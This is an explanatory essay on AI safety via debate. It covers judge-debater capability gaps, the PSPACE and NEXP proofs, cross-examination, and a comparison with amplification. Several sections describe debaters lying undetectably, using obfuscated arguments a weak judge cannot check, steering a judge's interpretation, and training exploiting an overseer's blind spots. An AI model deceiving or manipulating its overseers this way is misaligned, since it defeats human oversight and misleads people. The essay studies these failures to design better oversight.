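# Can AI safety via debate work however far the debaters outstrip the judge?

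## What does it mean for debate to tolerate a capability gap?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and the training process rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Much of its appeal is that the judge can apparently be far less capable than the debaters. How much less capable is harder to say, partly because people mean several different things by the "gap" that debate is supposed to tolerate.

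### Overseeing work that is too hard to check

Developers shape AI systems largely through feedback. The system produces an answer, a person or another program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This depends on the scores being right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training despite human judges' limited skill and time. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives a slightly sharper version, in which the overseer has far fewer resources than the system uses and cannot reproduce its reasoning, so the overseer cannot check an answer by redoing the work.

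A program can do the scoring in some domains, such as chess, where the rules determine who won. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points to the many tasks whose descriptions are subjective or fuzzy, where human judgment has to come in somewhere.

Tasks differ in how much help the human needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other tasks are beyond the person but easy to recognise when done well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gives the example of gymnastics, which he is bad at, though he can recognise a graceful flip. For still other tasks, an answer can look good but contain a hidden flaw, and the human needs a critic to point it out. The critic may also be wrong, in which case the human needs someone to criticise the critic. Debate continues this way until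 it reaches a question the human can decide.

### The debate game

In the simplest version a single game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The verdict becomes the training reward. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

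The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as picking the debater who said the most useful true thing. Developers need the full game only during training. Afterwards the system can stop at step 2 and just answer. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the games. They expect this model can be weaker than the debaters because they assume judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The design therefore allows for a gap between judge and debaters even before anyone builds a superhuman debater.

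"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and he would win if the game stopped there. Alice replies that Bali is out because the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They carry on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

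The game ends when a debater believes that no further statement would help, not when the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and equally sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service.

Alice also can't change her answer halfway. If she had replied to Bali with "no, Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short. The full case for a destination is an enormous tree of points, counterpoints and replies, and the debate follows only one path through it.

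A single path can be evidence about the whole tree if strong players chose it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner cannot assess a move by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play the game out from that move and then count the score. Both players must be strong for the result to be good evidence. If the side with the better position plays badly and loses, the beginner has learned little about the original move.

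All this assumes what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that a debater will find it harder to lie than to refute the other side's lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Neither debater is assigned to the false side, so both are free to argue for the truth. If refuting a lie is easier than lying, and the judge can recognise the refutation, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty.

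### P, NP and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used ideas from complexity theory to describe how hard a question a weak judge might be able to settle through debate. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. One such problem is putting a guest list in alphabetical order, which can be done by comparing every pair of names. That takes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 guests and about 20,000 for 200, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. A procedure whose work doubled with each extra guest would need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps for 100 guests, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

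NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. One example is sudoku on a very large grid. Filling in the grid may be hopeless, but checking the rows, columns and boxes of a completed one is routine.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer can work through the possible games one at a time, reusing the same memory, but there are an enormous number of games. Unlike the sudoku, this problem has no obvious short solution that someone could check, because a first move wins only if the first player has a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that.

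Each of these classes contains the one before it, and theorists generally believe that each is strictly larger. In the analogy, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, so on its own it can answer questions in P. If it checks answers from one powerful AI system, it can answer questions in NP. With two debaters who play optimally, it can answer any question in PSPACE, according to a theorem in the 2018 paper.

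### Optimal play and equilibrium

Optimal play means that each debater always makes the statement that serves it best against an opponent who does the same. Real systems only approximate this, and theorists usually describe the target as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player has reason to change. Three kinds of equilibrium appear in work on debate.

- In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same.
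- In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one debater commits to a strategy first, choosing the one that serves it best given that the other will then reply as well as it can.
- In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each debater has a strategy that is best whatever the other does.

The strength of a theorem about honesty in debate depends on which solution concept it uses. If honesty were a dominant strategy, it would be a debater's best choice however its opponent behaved. A Nash equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee, because each debater's strategy is only known to be best against the other's equilibrium strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that in *all* Nash equilibria of debate both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a newer form of the game and includes a result about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the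 debater making the argument commits to its strategy first.

None of these definitions guarantees that training will reach the outcome it describes. Buhl and colleagues sketch the argument a developer would have to make for the safety of a system trained by debate. In their sketch, the developer must show that training has reached an approximate equilibrium and, separately, that a system at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes.

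### Three different gaps

"Debate works only if the gap is small" could be a claim about any of three things.

The *judge gap* is the difference in ability between the judge and the debaters. The PSPACE theorem is about this gap, and people usually have it in mind when they call debate scalable.

The *debater gap* is the difference in ability between the two debaters. Irving and colleagues do want this gap to be small. If Alice is too strong, they write, "she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute." They address this with self-play, in which the same trained network plays both sides. If two copies of a vastly superhuman model debated in front of an ordinary person, the judge gap would be enormous, but there would be no debater gap.

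Even equally able debaters may not have equally easy tasks. Speaking second may give an advantage, for instance, and Irving and colleagues suggest playing each debate twice with the order swapped if it does. Some later theoretical work aims to protect the honest debater even from an opponent with more resources. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which the debater arguing for the truth needs only a limited number of computing steps, even if its opponent uses arbitrarily many. That guarantee assumes that the disputed computation breaks down into steps a human can judge.

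The *generation gap* is the difference between one AI model and its successor. It matters because a developer may use the current model to help supervise the next one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded by Tom Reed on 29 June 2026, Irving said that if a finished, well-behaved superintelligence could go back and supervise its own training, the training would go fine. But the finished model doesn't exist yet during its training, so weaker models must guide stronger ones, and he thinks nobody knows whether that works.

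The choice of judge determines how the generation gap affects the judge gap. If the judge is always a person, every new generation of models widens the judge gap, because the models improve and the person doesn't. If the judge is the previous model, the judge gap never exceeds one generation, but the verdicts are only as trustworthy as that model, whose own training relied on a still weaker judge.

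### Why the judge gap matters if AI improves quickly

*Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* sets out the basic worry that AI capability is climbing while human intelligence stays roughly fixed. Tools and institutions extend what people can do, sometimes dramatically, but they develop much more slowly than AI. A method that needs the overseer's capability to stay within some distance of the system's would work for a while and then fail, possibly without much warning.

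How much time that leaves depends on when superintelligence arrives. In the 2026 interview, Irving said he thought it would most likely arrive within two to three years, though he hoped for longer. He also expects a "phase shift" once models pass human level, because evidence about well-behaved models comes from systems still below human level in many respects. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in its 2025 research agenda that no known technical safeguard is reliable past AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

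An overseer that falls behind can also do harm, because training keeps exploiting its weak spots. Irving again uses Go as an example. A program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent, becomes a bad Go player, and loses horribly to anyone strong. A judge whose blind spots never change could have the same effect on debaters.

Debate looks attractive against this background because it seems to require the judge to reach a fixed level of ability rather than stay within a fixed distance of the debaters. Irving and colleagues (2018) argue that the complexity results point to some threshold of judge performance beyond which the debaters' own capacity is the practical limit. A person who clears that threshold today will still clear it when the models are a thousand times more capable. The paper leaves open whether people do clear it.

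### A strong claim and a weak one

The idea that debate tolerates any capability gap comes in two forms.

The weak form of the claim is that, given a good enough judge, the quality of the answers is limited by how capable the models are and how well developers can train them, not by supervision. The strong form is that people can safely rely on the outcome of a debate however far the debaters outstrip the judge.

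The 2018 paper concludes in favor of the weak form, though some of its phrases sound like the strong form. It says that its theorem corresponds to aligned agents "exponentially smarter than the judge," but "smarter" there refers to computing power. The judge in the theorem is slow, but it never makes an error and always understands what the debaters tell it. A human judge facing a superhuman debater may lack concepts as well as time. Irving and colleagues also warn that their complexity arguments are "analogies only", and the weak-form conclusion they draw is that, in theory, the limit can lie in the models and the training and "not the supervisory signal."

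The weak form does not imply the strong one. A system held back only by its own abilities can fail harmlessly, by admitting that it doesn't know, but it can also fail because one debater tells a lie that the other is not quite able enough to expose, and the judge then rewards a falsehood. Irving and colleagues draw this distinction: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Both failures are consistent with the weak form, because the models' capacity is the limit in each case, but the second is inconsistent with the strong form.

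Safety also involves more than correct verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes how a debater might establish a true claim while steering the judge towards a convenient interpretation of the evidence or influencing the judge's later decisions. Irving and colleagues say that training could be unsafe before it reaches equilibrium, even if the equilibrium is good.

Irving himself does not claim the strong form. In 2019 he called the ideal that debate aims for "a limiting state or a goal" that people would not actually reach, and in 2026 he said that none of the oversight methods now in use definitely works at scale. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a polynomial-time human and arbitrarily strong models in order to compare what different proposals could achieve in theory. People planning for real systems tend to consider smaller gaps. Buhl and colleagues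 assume a system only slightly superhuman, and Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at Google DeepMind, wants to keep the judge gap relatively small even with debate in place.

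## How can a weak judge check debaters of unlimited power?

To prove anything about debate, Irving and colleagues had to replace the human judge with something simpler, a program called H. It reads a question and the debaters' statements about it, then outputs 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". H must finish in polynomial time, but the debaters have unlimited computing power. If a winning statement exists, they find it, even if the search would take a real computer longer than the age of the universe. How hard a question H can settle depends on how many statements the debaters can make.

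### Adding statements one at a time

With no statements, H works alone and can answer only the questions in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a system learns to copy answers that people supply. The system can average out people's random errors, but otherwise it does no better than they do.

Now let Alice make one statement, x, before H decides. If the question q is whether a large sudoku has a solution, x is a filled-in grid, and H checks it. In symbols, with ∃ meaning "there is", the answer to the question is yes exactly when

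∃x. H(q, x) = 1

Questions of this form make up NP. Alice has unlimited power, so if she can't produce a grid that passes, no such grid exists. The machine-learning counterpart is reinforcement learning with a single agent, on tasks that a person can recognise but not perform, like the gymnastic flip.

Bob makes the second statement. Suppose the question is whether there is a holiday plan that stays within budget and works in any weather. Alice states a plan, Bob states the weather for each day, and H checks whether the plan holds up. With ten kinds of weather, a week can go ten million ways and a month can go 10<sup>30</sup> ways, so H can't try them all. It doesn't need to, because Bob will name a month that ruins the plan if there is one. With ∀ meaning "for all", the answer is yes exactly when

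∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when there is an x such that, for all y, H outputs 1. The order matters. If Bob had to announce the weather first, Alice would only need a plan for that one forecast, which is much easier to find.

Complexity theorists call this class Σ<sub>2</sub>P. It is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". A debate with a fixed number of statements, say seven, can solve problems only up to the corresponding level. Irving and colleagues let the number of statements grow polynomially with the length of the question. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

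### The proof

The proof in the 2018 paper takes only a few lines, because it relies on a textbook fact: any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula

∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1

with polynomially many alternations and a polynomial-time check at the end. Alice chooses the value for each "there is" and Bob chooses the value for each "for all". If the formula is true, Alice always has a choice that keeps the remainder true whatever Bob does next, so she wins. If the formula is false, Bob always has a choice that keeps it false, and he wins. Under optimal play, then, the winner of the debate gives the answer to the question.

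The hard part is the textbook fact, which Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in 1973. It is easier to see why it holds from *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At an "existential" branch it accepts if at least one of the continuations accepts, and at a "universal" branch it accepts only if all of them do. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), from the Computational Complexity blog, describes this machine as a game in which one player picks the next move at existential branches and the other picks it at universal ones. The machine accepts if the first player has a winning strategy. This game is very close to debate, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to the same 1981 paper.

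Chandra and colleagues proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time everything that an ordinary computer can solve with polynomial memory. The machine does this by repeatedly cutting a long computation in half.

Suppose a program's state, which is the contents of its memory plus its current position in the code, fits in 100 bits. The program has at most 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. If it ever returns to an earlier state it will loop forever, so any run that finishes must do so within about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. Alice claims that the program, started in state A, finishes in state C. H cannot replay a run that long, but Alice can name the state B that the program reaches halfway. Her claim then has two parts, that A leads to B in the first half of the run and that B leads to C in the second. Bob picks one half to dispute, Alice gives the midpoint of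 that half, and Bob picks again. After about 100 rounds they are arguing over a single step, which H runs to see whether Alice was right.

If Alice's original claim is false, then whatever she names as B, at least one of the two halves must be false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half, and this repeats each round until the false claim is a step small enough for H to check. If Alice's original claim is true, she names the real midpoint each time, so both halves are true and Bob has no false half to pick.

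The transcript of this debate contains about 100 midpoints of 100 bits each, or 10,000 bits in total, for a computation of up to 10<sup>30</sup> steps. In general, a program with S bits of memory needs roughly S rounds of S bits each, so the debate's length grows like S<sup>2</sup>, which is polynomial in the input size whenever S is.

Debate in this form also can't solve problems outside PSPACE. As with turn-limited Go, a computer can work out who wins by trying every line of play while remembering only the current one. Chandra and colleagues used this argument for their machine. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues apply it to debate in *Writeup*, which covers OpenAI research from late 2019. The memory required is the length of the transcript, which can't be longer than what the judge can read. Theorists therefore write the result as DEBATE = PSPACE, and *Favorite Theorems* states the older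 version as "Space is just alternating time."

The halving argument does not depend on how the final step works, so it still holds if that step consults a black box, which could be a person's opinion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that this is an advantage of having two debaters, since the single-prover theorem, IP = PSPACE, does not carry over to computations that consult a black box.

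### Counting primes

The 2018 paper illustrates the theorem with the problem of counting the primes up to some limit. Checking whether one number is prime takes polynomial time, but there are exponentially many numbers to check. The problem is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one by one and keep a running total.

In a small example, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge can check that her two figures add up to seven. Bob, who knows the true counts, disputes whichever half she got wrong.

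| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her figures for the two halves | True figures | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She had to put the extra prime somewhere, and wherever she put it, Bob would have steered the debate to it. If she had said six at the start and given the true figures throughout, her claim about any number Bob steered towards would have passed the judge's test.

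The debate took four rounds because halving 16 four times gives 1. In general, the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the range, so doubling the range adds one round. A range of a million takes about 20 rounds, and a range of 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100. In each round the judge does one addition, and at the end it tests one number.

The debaters do nearly all of the computation. Bob needs the true count for at least one half to know which half to dispute. For numbers of up to n bits, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for 100-bit numbers. The judge's computation grows with the logarithm of the range, while the debaters' grows roughly with its square root.

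The same method can settle arguments about averages and other statistics. But Irving and colleagues note that even a simple question, such as the mean of a large dataset, needs a logarithmic number of rounds, because the debaters have to narrow the dispute down step by step to a single data point. They also have to describe each subset in a way the judge can understand, which is easy for "the numbers from 9 to 16" but might not be for half of a pile of medical records.

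### Cross-examination

The prime-counting debate works only if everyone knows exactly what each claim means. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. One of the supporting claims is that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 gets counted twice, once in each half. If the range excludes 5, the halves don't overlap, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime left. The dishonest debater can wait to see which part the honest debater attacks, then choose whichever meaning defends it.

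Barnes and colleagues ran into this constantly when people debated physics problems. In a question about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air, and the whole argument doesn't work under either meaning. Honest debaters often failed to explain this in a few hundred characters to a judge who was already confused about displacement.

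Their solution was cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't tell which answer will be convenient. The honest debater can then quote the answer to the judge. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two such primes. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

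With AI systems, developers can make such copies by saving the model's state. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one proposal, one teammate from each side leaves the room. If a debater seems to have shifted their meaning, their absent partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question. The other side's absent partner then guesses which of the two answers came from the person who had been out of the room. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this version when they wrote about it.

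Cross-examination also extends debate to harder problems, at least in theory. Ordinary debate stops at PSPACE because Alice has to write out the full state of the computation at its midpoint, and that state has to fit in the transcript. If the program's memory is exponentially large, she can describe the state only vaguely. In the first round Bob can still find the error, because he knows exactly which state follows from the start and which state would lead to Alice's false ending. These differ in at least one bit, so he asks Alice for that bit and disputes the half of the computation that her answer makes false. After two rounds, though, the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Each may have exponentially many interpretations, and Bob can't find the error with any reasonable number of questions.

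Bob can get around this problem by questioning a copy of Alice from the start of the game. He can ask it, for example, "what is bit 12 of the state after a billion steps?" If the copy answers consistently, it is as though Alice had written out the entire computation in advance, at a length nobody could read. Bob knows what she would say because he is a copy of the same system. He finds the step where her imaginary record goes wrong and leads the debate there, so the judge reads only the few bits involved in that step. If Alice tries to change one of those bits, Bob quotes her earlier copy. The copies may answer partly at random, so he may have to ask several times before he gets a clear contradiction.

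Barnes and colleagues report that this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the exponential-sized version of NP. A problem in NEXP may have a solution so long that writing it down takes exponential time. An example might be a sudoku with 2<sup>100</sup> cells and a short rule for generating the clues. Alice could never show the judge the completed grid, but she could commit to one through her copies. If two cells in the same row held the same number, Bob could point to them.

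In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the hope this raised. It seemed that debate could reward any correct answer supported by an argument in which a human could understand each step, even if the argument was exponentially large.

Unlike ordinary debate, the NEXP result requires Bob to predict Alice's answers perfectly and her copies to have no way of coordinating. Barnes and colleagues also worried about the incentives, because each debater wants to agree with its own copies while being unpredictable to the other side, which is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move and have no private way to agree on one. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, which would leave it unclear what training should aim for.

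### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-length transcript may still be far too long for a busy person to read. Irving and colleagues observed in 2018 that the PSPACE theorem still holds if the judge can read only a few consecutive statements at a time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, which they call the debate query complexity of a problem. It counts the bits the judge reads from the question or the transcript, not how much the debaters write.

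Their basic protocol applies to circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each taking two bits and outputting one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. For a circuit with s gates, the debate goes like this.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her list or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits, then looks up Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs, which takes 3 more.

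If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong. The judge therefore needs at most log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits of a transcript over a million bits long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this method cross-examination too, although nobody questions any copies. As in the earlier method, one debater commits to a complete record and the other points to a single place in it.

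The same trick can then be applied to the judge. Any problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and the judge's program can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. So the debaters first hold the ordinary debate. Then Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have made on reading it, and Bob points to a mistake if there is one. The real judge checks only that step. For a question of n bits, the judge reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant multiple of log n.

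The converse also holds. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach only about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different places in the transcript. If ℓ is logarithmic, that number is polynomial, so the debaters can leave out everything else and the debate becomes short enough for the PSPACE argument to apply. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, where "/poly" means that the judge may also use a fixed set of notes, of polynomial length, for each question size.

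If an answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all n bits, which takes at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits of reading. Letting the judge flip coins and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers that minimum by at most about three bits. It would be hard to find a tractable problem for which the judge must read many more bits in this kind of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some problem in NP needed log<sub>2</sub> n + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates, whereas the best lower bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

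Their paper gives around 20 queries for a million-bit question "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". That is somewhat optimistic, because it ignores the constant inside O(log n). If the judge's program needs n<sup>2</sup> gates, the formula gives about 43 bits for the same question, and even a program with n<sup>10</sup> gates would need only about 200.

More importantly, the paper assumes all-powerful debaters. This hardly matters for the million-gate circuit, because an ordinary computer can run the circuit as Alice and check each gate as Bob. It matters a great deal for PSPACE, where Alice and Bob have to play the original debate perfectly before anyone starts checking the judge's arithmetic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the count stays logarithmic when debaters have limited power, and what happens to it when some of the steps are questions about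 human values instead of logic gates.

### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The theorem relies on the debaters' unlimited power at every quantifier. "There is an x" helps Alice only if she can find x, and "for all y" protects the judge only if Bob can find a y that breaks her claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes the original framework as assuming an honest strategy that can simulate a system for an exponential number of steps. In the game with 16 numbers, if Bob knew that seven was wrong but had to guess which half to dispute at each step, he would reach 15 one time in 16. With 2<sup>100</sup> numbers and a single false one among them, he would succeed about once in 10<sup>30</sup> debates. This weakness leads to obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are wrong but in which neither can find the error.

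The debaters must also be evenly matched, as they are in the theorem, where both are unlimited. If Alice could search everything and Bob could search only a little, a claim about all y would only have to hold for every y that Bob can find, and the judge would accept some false claims.

Chen and colleagues consider several assumptions possibly unrealistic, including that the debaters are equally able, that they have proper incentives, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last particularly worrying. The theorem doesn't assume truthfulness separately. The game is zero-sum, so if Alice says something false, a perfect Bob will expose it to win, whether or not he cares about the truth. This reasoning requires Bob to be perfect, so with weaker players truthfulness needs another basis, such as a general tendency for lies to be harder to defend than to refute.

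The judge can draw a conclusion from a single path only if the debaters play optimally. The formula covers all possible values of x and y, but the judge sees only one of each. If Bob had disputed 1–8 in the first round of the prime-counting game, Alice could have won by honestly defending her figure of four to the end. The judge would have seen nothing wrong in the transcript and accepted her false claim that there are seven primes up to 16.

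The judge decides only once, at the end, and the proof requires that decision to be right wherever the debate finishes. A judge who tests every number from 1 to 16 correctly except 15, which it believes is prime, is 94% accurate, but under optimal play it gets the count of primes wrong every time. If Alice gives the correct count of six, she will lose, because Bob can steer the debate to 15 and the judge will decide that she missed a prime. She is safe if she says seven and puts the extra prime at 15. The theorem still holds in a sense, but the debaters are now correctly counting the numbers this judge would call prime.

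Finally, the question has to break down into steps the judge can check. This is easier than it sounds in the theorem, which fixes the problem first and then lets us choose a judge to suit it. For a computation, we can choose a program that can run one step. With human judges, the person is given, and somebody has to find a way of breaking the question down that suits them. Irving and colleagues say that debate can combine many pieces of evidence well if they combine through a simple operation such as addition, as the prime counts do. They are not sure that it gives the right result in general.

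The steps also have to be deterministic. Suppose Alice claims that a fair coin, tossed 100 times, came up heads every time. Bob can dispute half of the tosses, then half of those, until only one remains. The judge then sees one coin landing heads, which is ordinary, so Alice can defend an absurd result. Bob could point to the long run of heads in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such an obvious sign always exists. Fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, would make the theorem hold again. However, they expect that real systems could not learn to play the resulting game, especially when small changes early on lead to large differences later.

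## Do amplification and weak-to-strong training need smaller gaps than debate?

The claim that debate tolerates any gap and its usual rivals don't holds up fairly well for weak-to-strong training, but mostly fails for amplification, which is supported by almost the same theorem as debate. Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of the model as assistants. Weak-to-strong training fits a strong model to a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it will do better than the labels.

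### A person with copies of the model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training signal for tasks such as setting economic policy, which a single person can neither do well nor judge. The method lets the person delegate. One round goes as follows, where X is the model in training.

1. The person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
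2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on the question and the combined answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly.
5. The next round starts with the improved X.

Beth Barnes explained the idea to Daniel Filan in 2021 using the holiday question. One copy looks up flights, another climates, and a third travel restrictions. Once a model has learned to imitate the person and these helpers as a unit, the person can hand subquestions to copies of *that* model, each of which does the work of a small team. The imaginary end point, which researchers call HCH (for "humans consulting HCH"), is a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

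At first X answers at random, so the person has to work without useful help. X learns to copy the person's answers to easy questions. X's help then makes the person slightly better at harder questions, and X learns to copy those answers too. After training, developers ask X directly instead of repeating this process, much as they can skip the debate once a debater is trained.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program stood in for the person. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the program always split the question well, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments didn't test whether people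 can do the same for messy real problems.

### Reaching PSPACE by recursion

The halving trick from the proof about debate works here too. Suppose the question is which state a program reaches from state A after 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The person asks one copy of X which state the program reaches after the first 2<sup>99</sup> steps. The copy answers B. The person then asks another copy which state the program reaches from B after 2<sup>99</sup> more steps, and passes on the answer. The person only has to relay states and, when the halving gets down to a single step, run that step.

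In the first round X learns to answer for one step, in the second for two steps, and in the third for four. After about 100 rounds it can answer for 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Each round only doubles what X can do, but the final X is as far beyond the unaided person as anything in the debate theorem. This relies on the same kind of assumption as the theorem, that X is powerful enough to learn the answers at every level.

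Irving and colleagues say they came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they call the two approximately equivalent. In their analogy, debate and amplification correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, one based on games of polynomial length and the other on recursion of polynomial depth. In such a recursion, each chain of subquestions is only polynomially long, even if the whole tree of questions is exponentially large.

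Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* in 2020. His original list came out as follows.

| Class | Problems it contains | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Market making |
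| NEXP | Have a solution, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a computer with no limit on time or memory | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

Recursive reward modelling is closely related to amplification. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as using human feedback to train agents on simpler subproblems. In market making, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and a second model looks for arguments that would change the prediction. A pointer is a reference to a text of any length, so a person can work on a very long text without reading all of it.

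Hubinger's proofs are lower bounds, so a proposal may reach further than its row in the table. A note on the post now says that the list is out of date, and a follow-up from July 2020 shows that amplification without pointers reaches EXP, which is further than its row. This works because the person can ask about one memory cell at a time, such as what cell 12 contains after a billion steps. The answer depends only on a few cells one step earlier, and the question stays short even if the program's memory is exponentially large.

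By this measure amplification reaches at least as far as ordinary debate, but the difference doesn't mean much in practice.

The cell-by-cell recursion goes back only one program step per level, so training that adds one level per round would need exponentially many rounds. If each level instead halved the number of steps, training would need about 100 rounds.

### Trusting an optimal model

In Hubinger's classification, a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time human can follow some training strategy under which any *optimal* model solves the problem. The human doesn't have to be able to check the answer. Hubinger points out that without optimal play, debate covers only problems whose answers a human can verify, which limits it to NP.

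A commenter on the post went further, arguing that nobody can build the optimal models these proposals describe, because nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. The safety arguments are about those optimal models, so the commenter concluded that they don't establish that any model people actually train is safe. Another commenter replied that polynomial time was only an analogy for what humans can do. On this view, a result about optimal models is still useful, just as researchers trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it converges under ideal conditions.

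The reply seems right about why the theorems are interesting, but it doesn't answer the objection. To rely on a theorem about the optimum, a person has to judge whether the model has reached the optimum, which may be no easier than judging whether its answer is correct. The objection applies equally to debate and amplification, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### When nobody thinks of the right question

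Irving and colleagues find one advantage for debate over amplification. They divide amplification into an Answerer, a Questioner that produces subquestions, and a Checker that combines the answers. The Answerer resembles a debater and the Checker resembles the judge. The Questioner has no counterpart in debate, because it learns by imitating the subquestions that people ask, whereas Bob learns by trying to beat Alice.

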